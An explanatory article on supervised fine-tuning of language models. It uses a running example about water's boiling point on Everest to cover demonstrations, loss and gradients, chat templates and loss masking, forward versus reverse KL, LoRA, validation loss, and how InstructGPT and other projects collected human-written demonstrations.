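# Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and its role in post-training

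## Pretrained models and the training that follows

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a method of training a language model by example. A developer starts with a model already trained on a large body of text, collects prompts paired with responses to imitate, and adjusts the model to make those responses more probable. SFT is standard in building chat assistants, where developers usually combine it with training based on comparisons or scores.

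Whether a language model responds to the question "At what temperature does water boil on top of Everest?" with a temperature depends a good deal on which training it has had. The answer is about 70 °C, because water boils once its vapour pressure matches the pressure of the surrounding air, and the air on the summit is thin. *Into Thick(er) Air?* (Matthews, Perry and colleagues, 2020) reconstructed the summit pressure from 1979 to 2019 and found a mean of 331 hPa, about a third of the pressure at sea level, which puts the boiling point near 71 °C. The extremes were 309 and 343 hPa, so the boiling point varies between roughly 70 and 72 °C with the weather.

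### Tokens and base models

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma et al., 2021) used a model with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of text. Given some text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate a passage, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when the model produces a special end token or the text reaches the maximum length.

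Pretraining sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model assigns a high probability to the token that came next in web pages, books and code. A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. It outputs a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. On the web, a question about boiling water on Everest might appear in a quiz or on a physics worksheet, followed by another question. So a base model given that question may well continue with "At what temperature does water boil in Denver? Why does pasta take longer to cook in the mountains?"

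Real base models behave like this. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook *The RLHF Book*, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may follow with the same question about Germany and Italy. Fortune (2022) described the same problem with OpenAI's GPT-3, which might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing more phrases like the request. Sometimes a base model gives the answer but keeps writing. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced "George W. Bush" and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, named Bush, gave his dates in office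 and stopped.

"Base" describes how a model was trained, though, and some base models already answer questions. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding text. A second model judged whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and the researchers called it a nearly pure base model. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data included question-and-answer pairs, and Liu and colleagues suspect that its developers trained on each question and answer joined together, which would make the models resemble fine-tuned ones from the start. Ordinary web text probably has a similar but weaker effect, since many websites list trivia questions with their answers, as Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) pointed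 out in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. A base model may therefore answer the Everest question straight away because its pretraining text made an answer the more likely continuation.

### Fine-tuning, post-training and demonstrations

Fine-tuning means further training a pretrained model's parameters on new data, usually a much smaller and more carefully chosen set. The amount of extra training can be small. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned for less than 2% of the number of steps used in pretraining. Post-training is the broader term for all training after pretraining, including SFT.

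The change is easy to see even in a small model. The RLHF Book suggests an exercise in which the reader fine-tunes a one-billion-parameter base model on No Robots, a dataset of human-written examples. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred steps, it gives concise answers and stops when they are complete. A fine-tuned model would answer the Everest question with something like "Water boils at about 70 °C on the summit of Everest, because the air pressure there is only about a third of that at sea level."

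A demonstration is a prompt and one response that the model is trained to imitate. The prompt is everything the model receives before it responds, including the question, any standing instructions from the developer, and any earlier turns of the conversation. The response is everything the model should then produce, up to and including the end token. It may contain a chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. A conversation with several assistant turns can supply one demonstration per turn, each with all the preceding turns as its prompt.

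Under this definition, a response is a demonstration if the model is trained to imitate it, regardless of who wrote it or how good it is. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes demonstrations as expert-written, which is narrower than current practice, since developers now also train on large sets of model-written responses. A response that gives the boiling point of water on Everest as 100 °C is also a demonstration if a developer trains on it, and the model will learn to imitate the mistake. A worked example that a user pastes into a prompt is not a demonstration in this sense, because it may guide the model's next response but doesn't change the model's parameters.

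### Preferences, checks and teacher probabilities

A demonstration provides a response but no information about the alternatives. After pretraining, developers also use three other signals, each giving different information about the Everest question.

A preference is a judgement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. Suppose one response reads "About 70 °C" and the other adds a sentence on air pressure. A person, or another model, picks the one they would rather receive. The two responses and the judgement form a preference pair. The judge need not be able to write a good answer, and the preferred response may not be good either. Developers train a reward model on many such pairs so that it can score any response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model under training writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring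 responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Lambert stresses that preference training works on whole responses, whereas SFT works token by token, and that it also shows a model what to avoid.

An automatic check is a program that decides whether an answer passes. For the Everest question, it might extract the number from the response, convert it to Celsius and accept anything from 69 to 73. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the result as the score. The model writes responses, and training makes those that pass more likely. The check ignores everything outside its rule, so "About 70 °C, because the summit is nearer the sun" would pass. Its advantage is that it stays the same as the model's responses change, whereas a reward model, as Liu and colleagues note, may lose accuracy on responses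 unlike those it learned from. People can write such checks for much of mathematics and programming, but it is hard to write one for a task like composing a letter of condolence.

The remaining signal is the probabilities that a second model, the teacher, assigns to possible next tokens. If a response so far reads "Water boils there at about", a demonstration supplies one next token, say "70". A teacher might give "70" a probability of 0.6, "71" a probability of 0.25 and "68" a probability of 0.05, with the rest spread over the other tokens in the vocabulary (the numbers are invented). The model being trained, called the student, learns to match all of these probabilities, and so learns that "71" is a reasonable alternative. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher scores each of its tokens.

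Which of these signals a method uses depends on what enters the training step. If a teacher model writes an answer and the student learns to imitate only the text, the answer is a demonstration. If a developer samples ten answers, discards those that fail a check and fine-tunes on the rest, the training is still SFT, because the check only selected the data.

### What "labelled" and "correct" mean

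The word "supervised" comes from an older kind of machine learning in which these terms have strict meanings. In a classification task, the model assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For instance, a dataset for natural language inference consists of pairs of sentences, and an annotator has given each pair a label that marks whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Labelled data are inputs with their labels attached. A prediction is correct if it equals the label, and whether it does is unambiguous even if the annotator made a mistake.

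Once such a dataset is turned into demonstrations, a correct answer can differ from the demonstrated one. One of the templates Sanh and colleagues used for this asks whether the second sentence is true if the first is, and replaces the three labels with "yes", "no" and "maybe". If the demonstrated answer is "yes", a model that writes "certainly" is correct but doesn't match it. Wei and colleagues saw a subtler effect. When a model can say yes in many ways, its probability is spread over all of them, so the word "yes" can get a lower probability than it should. To address this, they listed the permitted answers at the end of the prompt.

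Nobody could list every possible answer to the Everest question as a user would ask it. "About 70 °C", "roughly 71 °C", "some 160 °F" and a short paragraph on air pressure are all correct, but a demonstration contains only one of them. In SFT, "labelled" means only that somebody supplied a response. "Correct" can mean either true and useful or similar to the demonstration, and SFT rewards similarity. A response with the wrong number can still closely resemble the demonstration, while a true and useful one may not. Predicting each token is still classification, with the whole vocabulary as the classes and the demonstration's next token as the label, so "roughly" counts as a miss wherever the writer put "about". The loss function turns such misses into changes in the parameters.

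Many prompts have no single correct answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) sorted the prompts that OpenAI's customers had sent to its models. Only 3.5% asked for classification, while 45.6% asked the model to generate text, such as a short story about a bear who goes to the beach. The people OpenAI hired to write and judge responses agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which puts a rough limit on how well judgments of quality can replace a standard of correctness.

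### From single tasks to assistants

SFT grew out of the practice of fine-tuning a separate copy of a pretrained model for each task, such as translation or detecting the sentiment of a review. Two developments around 2020 made a single model for many tasks look practical. Researchers began to treat every task as producing output text from input text, and GPT-3 showed that a large model could take on a new task from a few examples in its prompt. In 2021 two groups combined these ideas by fine-tuning one model on many tasks at once, each phrased as an instruction in ordinary language. Wei and colleagues at Google, who called this instruction tuning, built FLAN, and Sanh and colleagues at many institutions built T0. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that the InstructGPT models, trained on both demonstrations and rankings, were now the default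 for the company's customers. OpenAI released its assistant ChatGPT late that year.

FLAN and T0 both tested whether fine-tuning a model on some kinds of task would improve its performance on kinds left out of the fine-tuning. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues sorted 62 existing datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, and fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on all the clusters except the one they meant to test. Without any examples in its prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. T0, with only 11 billion parameters, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from kinds of task it had not been fine-tuned on. Much of FLAN's improvement came from the instructions, since versions trained on the same inputs and outputs without them did substantially worse.

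The gains had limits. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters and below worse at tasks they hadn't been trained on, possibly because the training tasks used up their capacity. T0's results suggest that models much smaller than FLAN can still benefit. Instruction tuning also helped little on tasks that already consisted of finishing a sentence. FLAN improved on its base model in only three of seven such tasks, which makes sense because a base model is already trained to continue text. Academic datasets also didn't represent well what people ask of an assistant. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections, the models did slightly worse on customers' prompts than a GPT-3 fine-tuned on demonstrations that people had written for such prompts.

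## How one demonstration changes the model

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, where the loss is a number that training tries to make smaller. Only the data and the choice of which tokens count are different. For a prompt x and a demonstrated response made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gives a token after all the tokens before it, log is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over the response tokens. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the amount a token adds grows without limit as its probability approaches 0.

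Suppose the demonstrated answer to the Everest question is "About 70 °C", which splits into three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. (These numbers are invented, and the example omits the end token for simplicity.) The three losses are 1.61, 0.69 and 0.22, which total 2.53, or 0.84 per token. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the model would currently write exactly this answer 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8% of the time, and lowering the loss raises that probability.

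Training software usually averages the loss. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula as the summed loss divided by the number of response tokens in the whole dataset. Every token then has equal weight, so a 300-token answer has a hundred times the weight of "About 70 °C".

### From the loss to the parameters

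At each position the model's last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the program exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum. The gradient of the loss with respect to a score is the rate at which the loss rises as the score rises, and it has a simple form. For the demonstrated token it is the predicted probability minus one. For every other token it is just the predicted probability. At the first position of the example it might look like this:

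| Candidate first token | Probability | Gradient on its score | Effect of a training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| About (demonstrated) | 0.2 | −0.8 | score rises |
| Water | 0.3 | +0.3 | score falls |
| Roughly | 0.1 | +0.1 | score falls |
| All others together | 0.4 | +0.4 | each score falls slightly |

Training moves against the gradient. If a step could subtract these gradients from the scores directly, the probability of "About" would rise from 0.2 to roughly 0.38. In practice, the program works backwards through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to each score, then changes the parameters. The same parameters produce the scores for every other prompt, so a step taken for Everest will slightly shift what the model writes about Denver.

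The push is strongest where the model gave the demonstrated token a low probability, so it is 0.8 for "About" but only 0.2 for "°C". A demonstration that the model would almost certainly have written anyway changes very little. The gradient also doesn't depend on how bad the alternatives are. If the model gives "71" a probability of 0.3 and "100" a probability of 0.02 at the second position, training pushes "71" down fifteen times as hard as "100", although "71" is a fine answer and "100" is wrong by about thirty degrees. Some researchers reweight the loss to change how hard low-probability demonstrated tokens push, and the later discussion of generalisation covers their results.

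When the program computes the loss for "70", it feeds the model the prompt and the demonstrated "About", even if the model would more likely have begun with "Water". It does this because "70" is only a sensible target after the words that the demonstrator wrote. If the model wrote "Water" and was then trained on "70", it would learn to write "Water 70 °C". This practice, called teacher forcing, also takes little compute, because every token is known in advance and one pass through the network gives the probabilities at all positions. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used open-source training tool, describes shifting the tokens by one so that the target at each position is the next token. The drawback of teacher forcing is that the model never practises continuing from its own mistakes, which can build up over a long response.

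### Templates and masks

A conversation has speakers and turns, but a language model only receives a sequence of tokens. A chat template is a small program that converts the one into the other by placing special marker tokens around each message. The RLHF Book lists the three traditional roles as system (the developer's standing instructions), user and assistant. Suppose the assistant in the Everest example can query a weather service and does so before it answers. The template produces one sequence, in this order:

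| Piece of the sequence | Where it comes from | Counts in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the user's turn | template | no |
| "At what temperature does water boil on top of Everest?" | user | no |
| Markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's | template | no |
| Request for the air pressure at the summit | assistant | yes |
| Marker that ends the request | assistant | yes |
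| "331 hPa", between markers of its own | weather service | no |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | template | no |
| "About 70 °C" | assistant | yes |
| Marker that closes the assistant's turn | assistant | yes |

The closing marker counts because it is the end token. If the training software and the template use different end tokens, the model may not stop where it should, and Hugging Face tells developers to use the same token in both.

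Templates can differ even between models fine-tuned from the same base. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two assistants built on Mistral-7B that use different markers, and warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. This is probably because fine-tuning raised the probability of good responses after one particular sequence of tokens, and the demonstrations contain nothing like the wrong sequence. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, the model may continue writing the user's message. Adding a start token twice also hurts performance. None of these mistakes produces an error message, which is why an earlier post, Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023), called the damage "severe, silent performance degradation". The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that even a missing newline or a trailing space can significantly degrade a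 model if it makes the deployment format differ from the training format. These warnings come from people who maintain such systems, but they don't include measurements of how much performance is lost.

Leaving tokens out of the loss is called masking. The model still reads the masked tokens as context, but the program gives those positions a dummy label that the loss calculation skips. Masking is easy to forget. Hugging Face's trainer masks the prompt by default when the data come as prompts and completions, but when the data are whole conversations, the developer has to turn on a setting that restricts the loss to the assistant's messages.

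In *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data*, Sam Marks calls failing to mask users' messages out of the training loss by far the most common mistake he sees in empirical alignment research. Without masking, the model learns to write users' messages as well as replies to them. Marks describes a friend's customer-service model that made an extremely inappropriate sexual comment during a demonstration to a potential customer. A user had once sent that comment to the model, and it had ended up in the training text.

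People who replied to Marks were less sure that the mistake usually matters. One pointed out that training on a related side task often helps, and Marks agreed, saying he would be mildly surprised if the mistake often caused strange effects in ordinary commercial use. Another had found masking most useful when conversations contained long system prompts, because repeating the same instructions across many examples makes the model more likely to memorise them.

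Experiments give some support to those who doubt that the loss should exclude the prompt. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, trained on the prompts too and found that this helped most when long instructions came with short outputs, or when there were few training examples. They attribute the gain to reduced overfitting. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models, varying the weights on prompt and response tokens across five base models and three datasets. The standard weighting, zero for the prompt and one for the response, did not have the best average score in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best weighting beat it by 6.55% on average.

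That figure probably overstates the advantage of the alternatives. For each combination, it compares one fixed setting with the best of 35, chosen on the same benchmarks that supply the score, so some of the advantage is luck. When the prompt weight is zero, lowering the response weight only scales the whole loss by a constant, which can affect the step size but not what the model is learning to imitate. Full weight on both prompt and response, as in pretraining, was best in only one combination. Masking the prompt looks like a reasonable default, and a small prompt weight may be worth trying when responses are short.

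The RLHF Book describes two options for conversations with several turns. A developer can compute the loss on only the final assistant turn, or on every assistant turn, masking only the user's messages. The first option covers the same replies as the second if the conversation is split into one demonstration per assistant turn. Training on only the final turn makes more sense when the earlier replies are bad, for example when the user's second message corrects the assistant. Training on every turn in one sequence takes less compute, but it requires a template that renders earlier messages the same way whatever follows. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* calls such a template prefix-preserving. A template that deletes the chain of thought from earlier turns is not prefix-preserving.

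Tool outputs raise a similar question, because the model reads them but never has to write them. Training on them in SFT might teach the model something about what its commands do, since predicting what a command will print is ordinary next-token prediction, as in pretraining. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, says developers should always mask tool outputs and that failing to do so produces nonsense gradients, but this is too strong for SFT.

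Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Mask the Environment*, using 50,000 recorded sessions of a model working at a command line. Terminal output made up about 45% of the tokens. On single attempts at the tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 4.5% with the output masked and 4.4% with it counted in the loss. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 9.2% with masking and 7.9% without. After reinforcement learning, the smaller model solved 7.2% if its SFT had counted the output and 5.6% if it had not. The larger model still did worse on a single attempt if the output had been counted, but it solved more tasks when allowed sixteen attempts. Counting the output therefore did no great harm, and it may help a model that will go on to reinforcement learning, but the differences are at most a few times the sampling error.

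### Why the model covers every demonstrated answer

So far there has been one demonstration per prompt. If many people answered the Everest question, their answers would form a probability distribution P over responses, and the model has its own distribution Q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The sum runs over all possible responses y. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends on the order of P and Q. Here the demonstrators' distribution, P, comes first. This is the forward KL, which averages over what the demonstrators write. The reverse KL, KL(Q‖P), averages over what the model writes.

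SFT minimises the forward KL. The average loss over the demonstrators' responses is −Σ P(y) log Q(y), and, as *Retaining by Doing* (2025) sets out, this equals KL(P‖Q) plus the entropy of P, which measures how varied the demonstrators' own responses are. Training can't change the demonstrators, so the only way to lower the loss is to lower the divergence. It also follows that the loss can't reach zero if the demonstrators vary. (Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty turns out to minimise a reverse KL instead.)

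Now suppose half the demonstrators write "About 70 °C" and the other half "About 160 °F". Both are good answers. Here is how four possible models compare:

| What the model writes | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer half the time | 0 | 0 |
| Celsius 99% of the time, Fahrenheit 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Celsius always | infinite | 0.69 |
| "70 °C", "160 °F", "70 °F" and "160 °C", a quarter of the time each | 0.69 | infinite |

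SFT penalizes a model most for dropping one of the two answers. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that if a share *a* of the demonstrations gives some answer and the model gives it a probability *b*, the forward KL is at least a log(a/b) + (1−a) log((1−a)/(1−b)), which goes to infinity as *b* goes to zero. Keeping both answers doesn't help a user who would be happy with Celsius every time. If 5% of the demonstrators mistakenly wrote "100 °C", the model with the lowest loss would also write it 5% of the time.

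Both directions of the KL are lowest for the first model in the table, so the choice between them matters only if the model can't match the demonstrators. For example, a model that can't make the unit depend on the number can't give each correct answer half the time without also pairing numbers with the wrong units. Minimising the forward KL then leads to the last row, where half the answers are false, while minimising the reverse KL leads to a single correct answer, always Celsius or always Fahrenheit. Any current language model can match a unit to a number, but the same thing can happen with subtler dependencies, such as between an early step in a proof and a late one. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the two directions share an optimum only with enough capacity and complete optimisation, and that these conditions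 rarely hold when a small student learns from a large teacher.

Researchers call the forward KL mode-covering and the reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the distribution. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) illustrates the terms by fitting a student with one peak to a teacher with two. The forward KL spreads the student across both peaks, and the reverse KL fits it closely to one. The terms describe tendencies, and *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows mathematically that the two directions become equivalent when the teacher's distribution is nearly flat.

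Minimising the reverse KL might be preferable when one good answer is enough. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, suggests it for cases where a developer wants to imitate some aspects of the demonstrations and discard others, but points out that it needs answers generated by the model under training. It also needs an estimate of how likely the demonstrators were to give each answer. A file of written responses doesn't contain that estimate, but a teacher model can supply it.

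Mode-seeking can also hinder learning. In an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter student, *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) replaced the forward KL with the reverse. Accuracy on news facts that the student didn't know beforehand fell from 38% to 11%. On tool use, where the student already had some ability, it fell only from 66% to 56%. This fits the formula, because the reverse KL averages over what the student already writes, so a fact to which the student gives almost no probability barely affects the average. But all the other settings had been chosen for the forward KL, so a fairer comparison might show a smaller gap.

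### Learning rate, batch size and low-rank adapters

The learning rate scales the size of each parameter update. The batch size is the number of demonstrations whose gradients the program averages before each update. An epoch is one pass through the dataset. SFT usually makes smaller updates than pretraining. The RLHF Book gives the peak learning rates for the open model OLMo 2 as 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT.

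A developer can update all the parameters (full fine-tuning) or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. LoRA replaces each weight matrix W with W + γBA, where γ is a constant and B and A are two thin matrices (Thinking Machines, *LoRA Without Regret*). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, a rank-64 adapter has a B of 4,096 by 64 and an A of 64 by 4,096. Together, B and A have about 524,000 entries, or 3% as many. LoRA training needs much less memory than full fine-tuning, and one server can hold many adapters for the same base model.

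O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) measured these choices most systematically in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four datasets built for real customers, changing one setting at a time. Full fine-tuning reached a validation loss (the loss on demonstrations held out of training) at or below LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of the improvement. Raising LoRA's rank helped up to about 64. Thinking Machines found no difference between the two methods on small and medium datasets, but LoRA fell behind on datasets too large for the adapter's capacity, and it did worse relative to full fine-tuning when the batch size was large.

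Much of the apparent disagreement over LoRA comes from the learning rate. LoRA's best rate was about 10 times that of full fine-tuning in Thinking Machines' experiments and about 33 times in O'Neill and colleagues', so using the same rate for both puts one of them at a disadvantage. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods on classifying unsafe prompts, with learning rates fixed in advance, and full fine-tuning scored 2 points higher. But on validation data, LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its preset rate than at a better one, while the difference for full fine-tuning was only 0.2 points. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) likewise found that ordinary LoRA and a proposed improvement called DoRA performed similarly once both had a suitable rate.

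Models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning can score equally and still differ internally. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods change the structure of the weight matrices in very different ways. The choice of which layers get adapters may matter too. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that SFT changed the final layers of a network most, yet models with adapters only in the middle layers scored 37.5% on a set of school mathematics problems, against 28% for models with adapters in every layer.

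In O'Neill and colleagues' runs, the learning rate and the batch size each explained 7% or less of the variation in final loss, while the dataset explained more than half. This holds only within a sensible range of settings. The researchers excluded 38 of the 1,008 planned runs because training hadn't improved on the starting model, and all 38 used LoRA at the highest learning rate.

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports a different pattern for programming data, where batch size mattered most and one model's performance dropped sharply above a batch size of 512. The two results are probably compatible. O'Neill and colleagues never tested a batch size above 64, and the learning rate they found best for full fine-tuning was 30 millionths, while the programming runs used only one or two millionths. With steps that small, a large batch leaves too few updates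 per epoch for the model to learn much.

### When validation loss misleads

Ouyang and colleagues found in 2022 that the validation loss of InstructGPT's SFT models got worse after one epoch, but with more training the responses kept getting better scores from the reward model and better ratings from people. Stopping when the validation loss stopped falling, as developers often do, would therefore have been a mistake. They trained for 16 epochs and chose the final model by its reward-model score.

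O'Neill and colleagues saw the same split on much newer models. With 5,000 examples, validation loss reached its lowest point by about two epochs and then rose. After eight epochs, it had risen by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks. Yet a model judging by each customer's own criteria rated the responses as good as before or better. These ratings aren't fully independent evidence, because the training responses had been revised until they passed the same criteria.

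This probably happens because validation loss penalises confidence in an answer that differs from the held-out one, whether the difference is in wording or in fact. Say a held-out answer begins with "About", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.2 and "Roughly" a probability of 0.6. After more epochs, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.95. The loss on that token has risen from 1.61 to 3.91, but the model's most likely answer still begins with "Roughly" and is as good as it was.

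Validation loss can still help with some decisions, such as choosing a learning rate. O'Neill and colleagues found that when the model, dataset and method were fixed, runs with a lower loss generally got better ratings from the judge. The loss was unreliable for comparing model families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but still got worse ratings.

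However, a model can get good ratings on the task it was trained for while getting worse at others. O'Neill and colleagues also ran IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.78 before any fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning on customer-support data, it scored 0.73 at two epochs and 0.34 at eight. LoRA did not prevent the decline. Replacing a second pass over 5,000 examples with 5,000 new ones lowered the validation loss in every comparison, so it is better to train longer on new data than on repeated data. InstructGPT's 16 epochs may have been safer because its roughly 13,000 training prompts covered many kinds of request, while each of these customer datasets covered a single task.

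## Demonstrations written by people

A model trained by SFT imitates its demonstrations whether they are good or bad, so someone has to write good ones or at least recognise them. How hard this is depends on what the writer has to supply.

### Facts, solutions, judgements and actions

| What the writer supplies | Example | What makes it correct | Who can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact with one right value | The boiling point of water on Everest | It matches the world, within some tolerance | Anyone with a good reference work, or a program that stores the value |
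| A worked solution | Calculating that boiling point from the air pressure | The answer is right and every step follows from the earlier ones | Someone who can follow each step |
| A judgement call | Advice about a career | It meets a standard that competent people accept | Other competent people, who will partly disagree |
| A recorded sequence of actions | Fixing a bug in a program | The final state meets the goal, and no action did damage on the way | A test program for the final state, and someone who knows the system for the rest |

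Checking the final answer in a worked solution takes less skill than checking the steps. A reviewer who knows only the correct number would, like an automatic check, accept a demonstration that reaches it through incorrect physics. Written solutions also tend to leave out the writer's false starts, so they give a model few examples of someone noticing a mistake and going back.

A recording of a person's actions includes the person's false starts. A programmer may open six irrelevant files before finding the bug, and SFT makes the model more likely to do the same unless the developer cuts or masks those steps. Tests of the final program can also miss a failure if the programmer deleted the test that would have caught it.

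When a task calls for judgement, part of the response may still be easy to check. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa who also helps write fictional cases for training AI. One task is to write the developmental history of a pupil who needs an individual education plan, using interviews, school records and a medical report. Anyone with the file can check the dates in the history, but only someone who knows the work can judge whether it gives the right weight to trouble at home, and two social workers might disagree about that.

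Many requests call for several of these things at once. The Information's *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI’s Business Model?* quotes a question that OpenAI put to biologists with PhDs. They had to summarise the laboratory methods for measuring how variants in regulatory DNA affect gene expression, and then suggest the best one for a large study with a budget under $50,000. The choice of method is partly a judgement call, so a reviewer could accept every fact in the answer and still dispute the recommendation.

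### How OpenAI collected InstructGPT's demonstrations

OpenAI described its collection of demonstrations for InstructGPT in unusual detail in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model responses, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts, and the researchers rated these responses from 1 to 7. Because OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for. The rough cut-offs were 75% agreement with the researchers and an average rating of 6, though the final choice was subjective.

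The researchers then needed prompts. Customers seldom sent instructions to the ordinary GPT-3, presumably because it followed them badly, so the contractors had to write the first prompts. For some, contractors chose any task they could think of, as long as the tasks were varied. Others combined an instruction with several worked examples. The rest were based on uses that people had described when they applied to join OpenAI's waiting list. To protect the applicants, a separate contractor first rewrote those descriptions in vague terms.

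OpenAI trained a first model on this material and released it in beta in early 2021. Customers then began sending instructions, which the researchers collected from the Playground, a web page for trying out models. OpenAI notified users there that it might train on their prompts. The researchers removed near-duplicates and personal information and took at most about 200 prompts from any one organisation.

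The final training set had 12,725 prompts, 11,295 written by contractors and 1,430 by customers. People wrote fewer demonstrations than that, because when an instruction came with several examples, the researchers made several demonstrations from it by changing which examples served as context. The responses were also short. Their median length was 18 tokens when a contractor wrote the prompt and 39 when a customer did, which is a sentence or two.

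The researchers gave the contractors written instructions and revised them as confusing cases came up. Contractors had to infer what the user wanted, skip prompts where that was very unclear, and take unstated wishes such as truthfulness into account. They could ask about edge cases in a shared chat room. When producing training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, OpenAI asked evaluators to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. The paper includes an excerpt from the evaluators' instructions, some of which are quite specific. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good response refutes the premise.

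The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time when ranking responses, compared with the 50% expected if two people chose between two responses at random. This rate doesn't measure how often two contractors would have written similar demonstrations. OpenAI's selection of people who agreed with its researchers doesn't seem to explain the contractors' agreement, since a second group that had not taken the selection test agreed slightly more often, at 77%.

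### Volunteers and employees

Most researchers outside the large companies couldn't pay for such a team. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) published 161,443 messages in 35 languages, nearly all written by more than 13,500 volunteers, who also rated and ranked one another's work. Volunteers wrote so many prompts that the organisers drew lots to decide which to continue, and 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations contain only an opening prompt. A few contributors wrote a large share of the data.

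In the same year, the software company Databricks asked its staff to write demonstrations for its model Dolly. Close to 5,000 employees in 40 countries wrote 15,000 demonstrations in a game-like contest, according to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). Databricks told them not to use any web source except Wikipedia. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, acknowledged that the employees weren't representative of the world's population but thought their examples would still suit business uses.

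### What AI companies buy from experts

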